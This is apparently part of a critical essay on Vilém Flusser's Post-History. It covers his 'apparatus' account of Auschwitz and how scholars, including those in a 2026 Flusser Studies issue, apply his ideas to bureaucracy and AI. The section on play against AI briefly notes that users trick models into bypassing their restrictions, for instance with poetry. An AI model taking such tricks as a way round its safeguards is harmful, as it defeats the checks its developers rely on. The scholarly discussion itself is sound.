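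Elsewhere Flusser writes as if people could have prevented Auschwitz. In the 1969 article he recalls the early days of Nazism, when it still looked comic, and says there might have been no Eichmann if people had taken it seriously then. In the chapter itself he says that whether it happens again depends on whether people become conscious of what happened. So his remarks support only the claim that Auschwitz was possible.

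The fact that European civilisation made the camps possible is enough to refute the comforting view that they had nothing to do with it, but not enough to condemn that civilisation. The same culture produced the abolitionists, the people who hid Jews in their homes and the judges at Nuremberg, and if we blame a culture for everything it makes possible, we should also give it some credit for them. Flusser concedes that the West has other virtualities, but he claims, without argument, that apparatus have "infected" every one it has yet to realise.

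### Hatred and choice

Objectification may explain how the killers could treat people as things, but it cannot explain why they chose Jews. A tendency to objectify everyone gives no reason to target one group, so the explanation must also include antisemitism. Flusser rules this out by denying that any particular ideology produced the camp. Horkheimer and Adorno, whose theory was just as sweeping, devoted a chapter to antisemitism.

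Flusser knew of evidence that pointed the other way. In February 1982 he gave a talk in New York about the photographs that Joe Heydecker, a German soldier, had taken in the Warsaw ghetto in 1941. *Quando as palavras falham* (Bornhausen, 2021) summarises Heydecker's testimony that guards shot children who tried to smuggle in bread and beat old men until they bled, often while spectators shouted encouragement. An apparatus does not need such encouragement to function. Heydecker entered the ghetto four times with a camera, against orders and at the risk of a court martial. When officials later searched his wife's home, she smiled and showed them her cupboards while the negatives lay hidden under worn clothes.

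Historians have found both conformity and conviction among the killers. Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), studied a German police battalion of about 500 men. Before their first massacre, at Józefów in Poland in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped forward. Browning emphasizes conformity and deference, which fits Flusser's argument. But the men had a choice, and they shot their victims at close range rather than tending a machine.

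Eichmann fits the theory less well than Flusser supposed, because he had made the program's goal his own. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on interviews he gave to a fellow Nazi in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted.

Flusser's image of cogwheels is also misleading about the prisoners. An SS man could ask for a transfer, while a prisoner who stopped working faced death. The prisoners who came closest to functioning towards their own annihilation were those whom the SS forced to work in the Auschwitz crematoria, and in October 1944 they attacked their guards and set one of the buildings on fire.

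The programmers also kept some control over the program. Late in 1944 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had the gassings at Auschwitz stopped, and the SS began dismantling the crematoria. The killing continued on the forced marches that winter, as Flusser could answer, but guards shooting stragglers are a poor example of a machine that runs by itself.

The idea of an apparatus works well as a narrower explanation of how fanatics who wanted the Jews dead could rely on railway clerks and technicians who did not share their zeal. Each of them had only a small job to do and a vocabulary that made it sound like any other job.

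### Camps, supermarkets and offices

Flusser writes that apparatus are "all just like Auschwitz". He concedes that later ones will be less brutal, but says that the form they take does not matter. "Our Rhythm", the essay on supermarkets and cinemas, likewise moves straight from everyday life to the camp. Citton admits that this makes readers, himself included, uneasy because it likens a crime against humanity to ordinary behaviour. He defends it because a history that confines Nazism to 1930s Germany lets everyone else feel safe, whereas Flusser shows the horror in shopping and entertainment. For Citton, understanding the horror means recognising what could lead people to repeat it, so that they can prevent it, and does not mean excusing it.

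Preventing a repetition is a good reason to compare Auschwitz with other institutions, but it calls for finer distinctions than Flusser draws, because people ignore warnings that are raised too often. To prevent one, people need to know which institutions are dangerous. It would help to ask whether the people inside can leave and whether anyone outside can overrule the staff. A customer in a shop, for example, can walk out. The freedom to leave is a deeper difference than the labels and ideologies that Flusser tells his readers to look past.

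His 1969 article handles the matter better. It distinguishes the destructive apparatus, which terrifies the people caught in it, from the trivial kind, which strikes them as comic and futile. But it calls the distinction provisional and dangerous, because Nazism had once looked comic too. On this view, we have reason to watch a trivial apparatus early because it can become murderous, without pretending that the two kinds are already the same.

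## How the book is used in debates on automation, bureaucracy and AI

Writers on automation, bureaucracy and AI often borrow Flusser's terms "apparatus", "program" and "functionary", but many take them from his other books, usually *Towards a Philosophy of Photography*, also from 1983. That book ends with photographers who win some freedom by playing against the camera. *Post-History* makes larger claims, about Auschwitz and the end of politics, and gives more cautious advice. Writers who know only the photography book may therefore think Flusser was more hopeful about whole societies than he was.

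### Bureaucracy and data

In his afterword to *Post-History*, Citton argues that the functionary is more relevant than ever, now that algorithms are everywhere and institutions add layers of opaque procedure in the name of transparency. He gives the example of a taxi or Uber driver, whom a self-driving car can replace because the job reduces the driver to moving a customer from one place to another. He adds that the "autonomous" car shows how little autonomy the driver ever had.

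A machine's ability to do someone's job is poor evidence that the person was only a function. The example shows what the firm pays for, but we learn less from it about the driver, who may also wait until an elderly passenger has found her keys.

Citton also applies the passport example, in which the document becomes more real than its holder, to economic policy. He argues that systems built to maximise growth will sacrifice actual lives to GDP, unemployment rates and shareholder profits, without anyone intending harm. But he also counts the calculations of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, among the products of functionaries. This weakens his case, because it shows that figures can reveal harm that individuals would not notice, even though they can also hide people. Nobody can feel a global average temperature. People know about warming because thousands of functionaries recorded readings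 in a standard code, and Citton relies on that knowledge when he writes about ecological collapse.

He also sees the economy of big data in Flusser's remark that audience talk serves the media as feedback. This fits a platform that records what its users say and adjusts what it shows them. But users also gain new information, not only the apparatus. Patients with a rare disease, for example, learn from one another by comparing treatments in online groups, while the company learns about them.

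### Work and the will

In *A vontade do aparelho* ("The Will of the Apparatus"), Ferreira and Baitello Junior (2024) base their account of the functionary on *Gerações*, Flusser's typescript of the 1960s, rather than *Post-History*. The typescript follows a functionary's career from hiring to retirement. The more often functionaries go round the circles of an apparatus, the more alike they become. Flusser calls this redundancy, a term from information theory. If a misprint turns the Portuguese word "letra" into "l*tra", readers still recognise it, because "e" is so common that they can supply it. A functionary who has become as predictable as that letter is just as easy to replace. Promotion relieves the tension of going in circles, and then a new circle begins. Retirement transfers the functionary to the department of consumption.

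Ferreira and Baitello Junior argue that leisure offers no escape either, because apparatus now produce the culture that people consume in their time off. In ancient Greece, slave labour gave free men leisure for politics and philosophy, and culture came out of that leisure. Ferreira and Baitello Junior repeat Flusser's claim that someone who listens to a concert at home every night gets less from music than someone who hears three in a lifetime.

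They conclude that modern people acted on their own will, whereas functionaries carry out the will of the apparatus. "Will" can only be a metaphor here, because an apparatus such as a payroll system has no desires. The metaphor also hides the difference between a bad rule that lasts because it benefits somebody and one that lasts because nobody has the authority to repeal it. These cases need different remedies. They adopt Flusser's solution of resigning from the whole model, which is easier for people with savings. They also overlook the advantages of being replaceable. A nurse, for example, can go home at the end of her shift because a colleague can do the same work.

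In *The Relationship between Vilém Flusser and Günther Anders*, Martinisi compares Flusser's response to this loss of agency with that of Anders, a German philosopher who argued in 1956 that technology had outrun people's ability to grasp its consequences. Martinisi finds that both worried about the official who does harm from behind a desk, and he adds drone warfare as a current example. Anders wanted people to refuse, while Flusser wanted them to learn the rules of the game and bend them. Martinisi sides with Flusser, citing the Arab Spring, climate activism and citizens who check false stories together as evidence that users can reprogram the media.

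He cites both 1983 books but attributes to *Post-History* a line from the photography book about photographers playing against their plaything. The error matters because *Post-History* is closer to Anders than his contrast suggests. Citton places it halfway between Anders's despair and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's exalted hopes for technology. The Arab Spring is also a mixed example, since protesters organised on social networks that governments also searched to find them.

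### The user as functionary

In May 2026 the journal *Flusser Studies* published a special issue on AI, with 29 contributions by 32 authors. Of these, Zhou's *Vilém Flusser's Media Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* argues most directly that AI turns its users into functionaries. It relies on *Communicology*, *Does Writing Have a Future?* (1987) and Flusser's book on photography, and does not cite *Post-History*.

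Zhou contrasts commandments with programs. A commandment has the form "you should" and presupposes a person who is free to disobey and responsible for the choice, whereas a program has the form "if … then", which contains no duty and leaves nobody to argue with. Writing used to require people to remember, select and arrange things, but now someone can ask a language model for 200 words on being lost in the rain and get them at once. Zhou concludes that such users have become "input-ports" for the machine.

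A language model takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it and repeats the process. The resulting passage is usually new in its wording, though Zhou describes the model as if it matched the keywords "lost" and "rain" to the best available fragment. Even so, a user who accepts whatever the model produces has contributed little.

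A lot depends on what the user does with the program's output. In the same issue, Daein Cheong, an architect, describes using an image generator to make an eleven-minute film of still pictures. The work shifted from designing images to adjusting and selecting what the program offered, which sounds like Zhou's functionary. But Lenot and his co-editor, Baruch Gottlieb, write in their *Introduction* that the process remained one of active judgement. That seems right, since film directors also choose among takes. Discarding ten results and rewriting the request is different from pasting the first answer into a report, even with the same program.

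Zhou also warns of a "new illiteracy" that will exclude people who cannot write prompts. Flusser applied the idea to people who cannot read computer code. Chatbots have lowered the barrier for them, because anyone who can write an ordinary sentence can now give a computer instructions.

Burk's *Cybernetic Memories* cites *Post-History* on Auschwitz and for the idea that people hand over the work of remembering to machines, but it takes its definition of the functionary from Flusser's book on photography. Burk distinguishes memory as storage from memory as impression. A skier's ability to turn, for example, is impressed on the body through falls and repetition, and cannot be looked up or downloaded. Burk fears that people who leave remembering to machines will lose this deeper kind of memory, and that AI, which extrapolates from past data, can only repeat the past.

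The worry about learners is reasonable, because a student who gets an essay from a chatbot misses the practice of writing it. The contrast between people and machines is less convincing. Training adjusts a language model's billions of numbers slightly after each error, which resembles Burk's groove more than a filing cabinet. The model does not look up its answers in a stored copy of its training texts. In a footnote, Burk reports that the essay's phrase "the skier is the turn" came from Google's chatbot Gemini, in a conversation about the kind of bodily memory that AI lacks.

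### Creation and simulation

In an article in Flusser Studies, Marcel Marburger draws on Flusser's essays about universities, aesthetic education and the effects of tools on consciousness. He argues that AI can simulate creativity but cannot be creative, because programmed processes rule out surprise. Yet in 1996 EQP, a program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s and that the logician Alfred Tarski had failed to solve.

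The machine's proof was already implicit in the axioms, but so is every proof that a human mathematician finds. Flusser's own chess player also looks for new moves among those the rules already allow. If finding such a move is creative, Marburger cannot deny that the machine is creative just because its proof was contained in a program. Marburger would need another reason, such as the machine's lack of experience or intention.

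He also worries that people who delegate intellectual work will lose their independence of thought, and this concern becomes more serious as the machines improve. EQP's proof also counts against Citton's inference about the driver, because nobody would conclude from the proof that Tarski was a functionary.

### Whether language models are post-historical

In *Most-Historical Apparatus*, Gottlieb disputes that AI belongs to post-history. He works mainly from Flusser's essay "Crisis of Linearity" and late interviews, and does not cite *Post-History*. Gottlieb argues that if history means linear, causal thinking, a chatbot is "most-historical all the way down". Its circuits pass signals in sequence, its code runs step by step, and a written question sets off a chain of calculations that ends in a written answer.

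Flusser could accept nearly all of this, since film cameras and chatbots both work by cause and effect. His claim is about how people experience the output and what they can do with it.

The written output of chatbots is harder to reconcile with the claim in *Post-History* that images have displaced texts as the dominant media. Chatbots produce lines of writing, often with premises and conclusions, which users read from beginning to end. This may affect people's thinking, but not in the way Flusser expected television to.

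On the other hand, language models fit his definition of a program better than most of his own examples do. They have fixed rules and an enormous range of possible outputs, and chance usually helps to decide which ones occur. If the model gives every possible next word a nonzero probability, then every text up to its length limit is a virtuality that will turn up if the model runs forever. A long passage could take far longer than the age of the universe to appear. One that depends on 100 successive choices, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a machine producing a billion passages a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10²⁷. Many services discard the least likely words before the model picks one, so they exclude some of the improbable results that Flusser valued most.

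### Who owns the apparatus

The most important gap that contributors find in Flusser concerns money. Lenot and Gottlieb write that capitalism is a paradigm "Flusser studiously avoids", and the business motives behind new technology play no part in his critique. His theory makes this omission easy, because if nobody directs an apparatus, it seems naive to ask who is behind it. But people can profit from a system they do not direct, as landlords profit from a housing shortage they did not plan, and those profits may give them a reason and the means to keep it going.

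Luciana Nacif's article in Flusser Studies starts from Flusser's idea, in his short essay "The Factory", that to understand an era one has to decode its factories. She follows generative AI through rare-earth mines, chip plants, data centres, submarine cables and the people who prepare its data. Nacif concludes that this system is the product of particular political and economic choices and that people could choose differently. This conflicts directly with Flusser's view that programs escape their programmers. Her account is also more useful to anyone who wants to change something, because they can put pressure on a mine's owner or contest a data centre's permit.

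In the same issue, Alaz Okudan responds to Flusser's unpublished essay "On Being Subject to Objects". Flusser hoped that if machines took over the physical work of making things, people could finally concentrate on deciding what was worth making. Okudan argues that automation has mostly moved this work out of sight, to underpaid workers, power grids and extraction sites.

Gottlieb argues that ownership shapes a chatbot's output. He considers the point at which a model stops generating political, because computing costs money and the owners decide how much to spend. This is only partly right, because models usually end an answer with a stop signal learned in training, although companies also set limits on length. His argument works better for the topics a model refuses to discuss, which depend heavily on the company that trains it.

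Flusser was aware of the issue but did not develop it. Gottlieb quotes a 1979 letter to the communication theorist Abraham Moles in which Flusser says that Greek democracy rested on the labour of slaves and women and that this has not changed since. Gottlieb thinks that only a socialist revolution can create the equality that Flusser's hopes for dialogue require. Flusser had an answer to this. He counted the Gulag as an apparatus, and Gottlieb quotes him calling the communist party's apparatus "terribly oppressive". A passport office can keep the same procedures under a new owner, so questions about ownership should be asked alongside Flusser's questions about procedure, not instead of them.

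### Play or withdrawal

Several contributors look for ways to play against AI as Flusser's photographers play against the camera. Lenot and Gottlieb report that the artist Lionel Bayol-Thémines installs image models locally, which frees him from the restrictions of online services, and repeats carefully worded prompts until he gets aberrant pictures. Other contributors discuss users who trick models into bypassing their restrictions, for instance with poetry.

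Giraud, in *Ghosts in the Machine (the Anabasis hypothesis)*, doubts that such play can achieve much against programs as interconnected as those of AI, and he quotes *Post-History* repeatedly in support. He also cites a 1984 text in which Flusser says that people can program small apparatus for themselves, but that doing so usually takes specialised knowledge and more time than a human life allows. Flusser adds there that elections, strikes and revolutions end up giving programs the feedback they need to become more efficient. On this view, when a poem gets past a filter, the company can use it to find out what to repair.

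Giraud also argues that algorithms address a statistical double of each person, assembled from digital traces, and gradually train the person to resemble it. He therefore turns to a passage in *Post-History* where Flusser recommends retreat on the model of abbeys and convents. Flusser says the culture survived even though the monks disappeared. Retreat is meant to preserve people's dignity as subjects, and Flusser does not expect them to enjoy it. Giraud takes it to mean becoming hard to calculate. He compares it to the Greek soldiers' march home through hostile country in Xenophon's *Anabasis*, except that there is no home to reach. His modern examples are the photographers Henri Cartier-Bresson, who stopped taking pictures, and Garry Winogrand, who left hundreds of rolls of film unprocessed when he died.

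Giraud answers two objections. The first is that monasteries helped to invent work by the clock, so they are an odd refuge from programmed life. He replies by citing Rabelais's fictional Abbey of Thélème, which had no clocks. The second is that people in Silicon Valley also like retreats, and Steve Jobs spent time in an Indian ashram. He replies that these retreats serve efficiency, whereas Flusser's retreat is a necessity that brings no comfort.

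Giraud does not discuss people who need to be visible. If a woman's residence permit misspells her name, the office cannot tell who she is, and disappearing from its records would make things worse for her. Withdrawal is safer for famous photographers, though others may still override their wishes. After Winogrand died, curators had many of his films developed and exhibited some of the pictures. Giraud also leaves out half of what Flusser says about artists in "Our Inebriation", where they withdraw in order to come back and publish what they found. The monasteries likewise preserved culture because monks copied books that other people later read.

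### Whether Flusser foresaw today's AI

Many admirers treat Flusser as a prophet. In *Vilém Flusser*, a 2019 dossier of his French essays in the journal *Multitudes*, Citton, Masure and colleagues present him as probably the first thinker to grasp what digitisation would do to human life. Masure adds that Flusser glimpsed self-learning systems of the kind now called deep learning. Zhou also calls Flusser's insight prophetic, but concedes that he never worked out a theory of AI.

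Lenot tested part of this reputation by compiling Flusser's uses of the term "artificial intelligence". The earliest he found is in a lecture in Marseille in April 1982, more than a year after Flusser finished the Portuguese manuscript of *Post-History*. Flusser kept using the term until his death, often for computers in general. In *Into the Universe of Technical Images* (1985), where it appears 19 times, he sometimes meant computer-generated pictures, and in a talk that November he called the photographic camera an artificial intelligence. According to the abstract in Flusser Studies, these uses clearly have little to do with what AI means today.

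The compilation is not exhaustive. In *Does Writing Have a Future?*, Flusser used "artificial intelligence" mainly to mean automatic processes that combine symbols into grammatical constructions approximating meaning, which roughly describes a chatbot. But computer programs had been producing plausible sentences since the 1960s, so he was partly describing what already existed.

Flusser's best prediction dates from 1974 and is not about AI. In a passage that Citton quotes, he imagines a future television that resembles a telephone with a screen, or a typewriter with a screen connected to a computer. The device is recognisably a smartphone. He says that if such devices formed an open network, everyone could "publish" and society would gather in a planetary agora. Yet in *Post-History* he says that conversation in networks merely feeds the mass media. Because he predicted both a worldwide public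 forum and its opposite, one of the two was bound to look right. Anyone who counts his successes should also count his hope that automation would free people to think about values.

The book can still be useful for thinking about AI, even if it did not predict it. When an office trusts a passport over the person presenting it, the fault is the same whether a clerk or a computer compares the documents.
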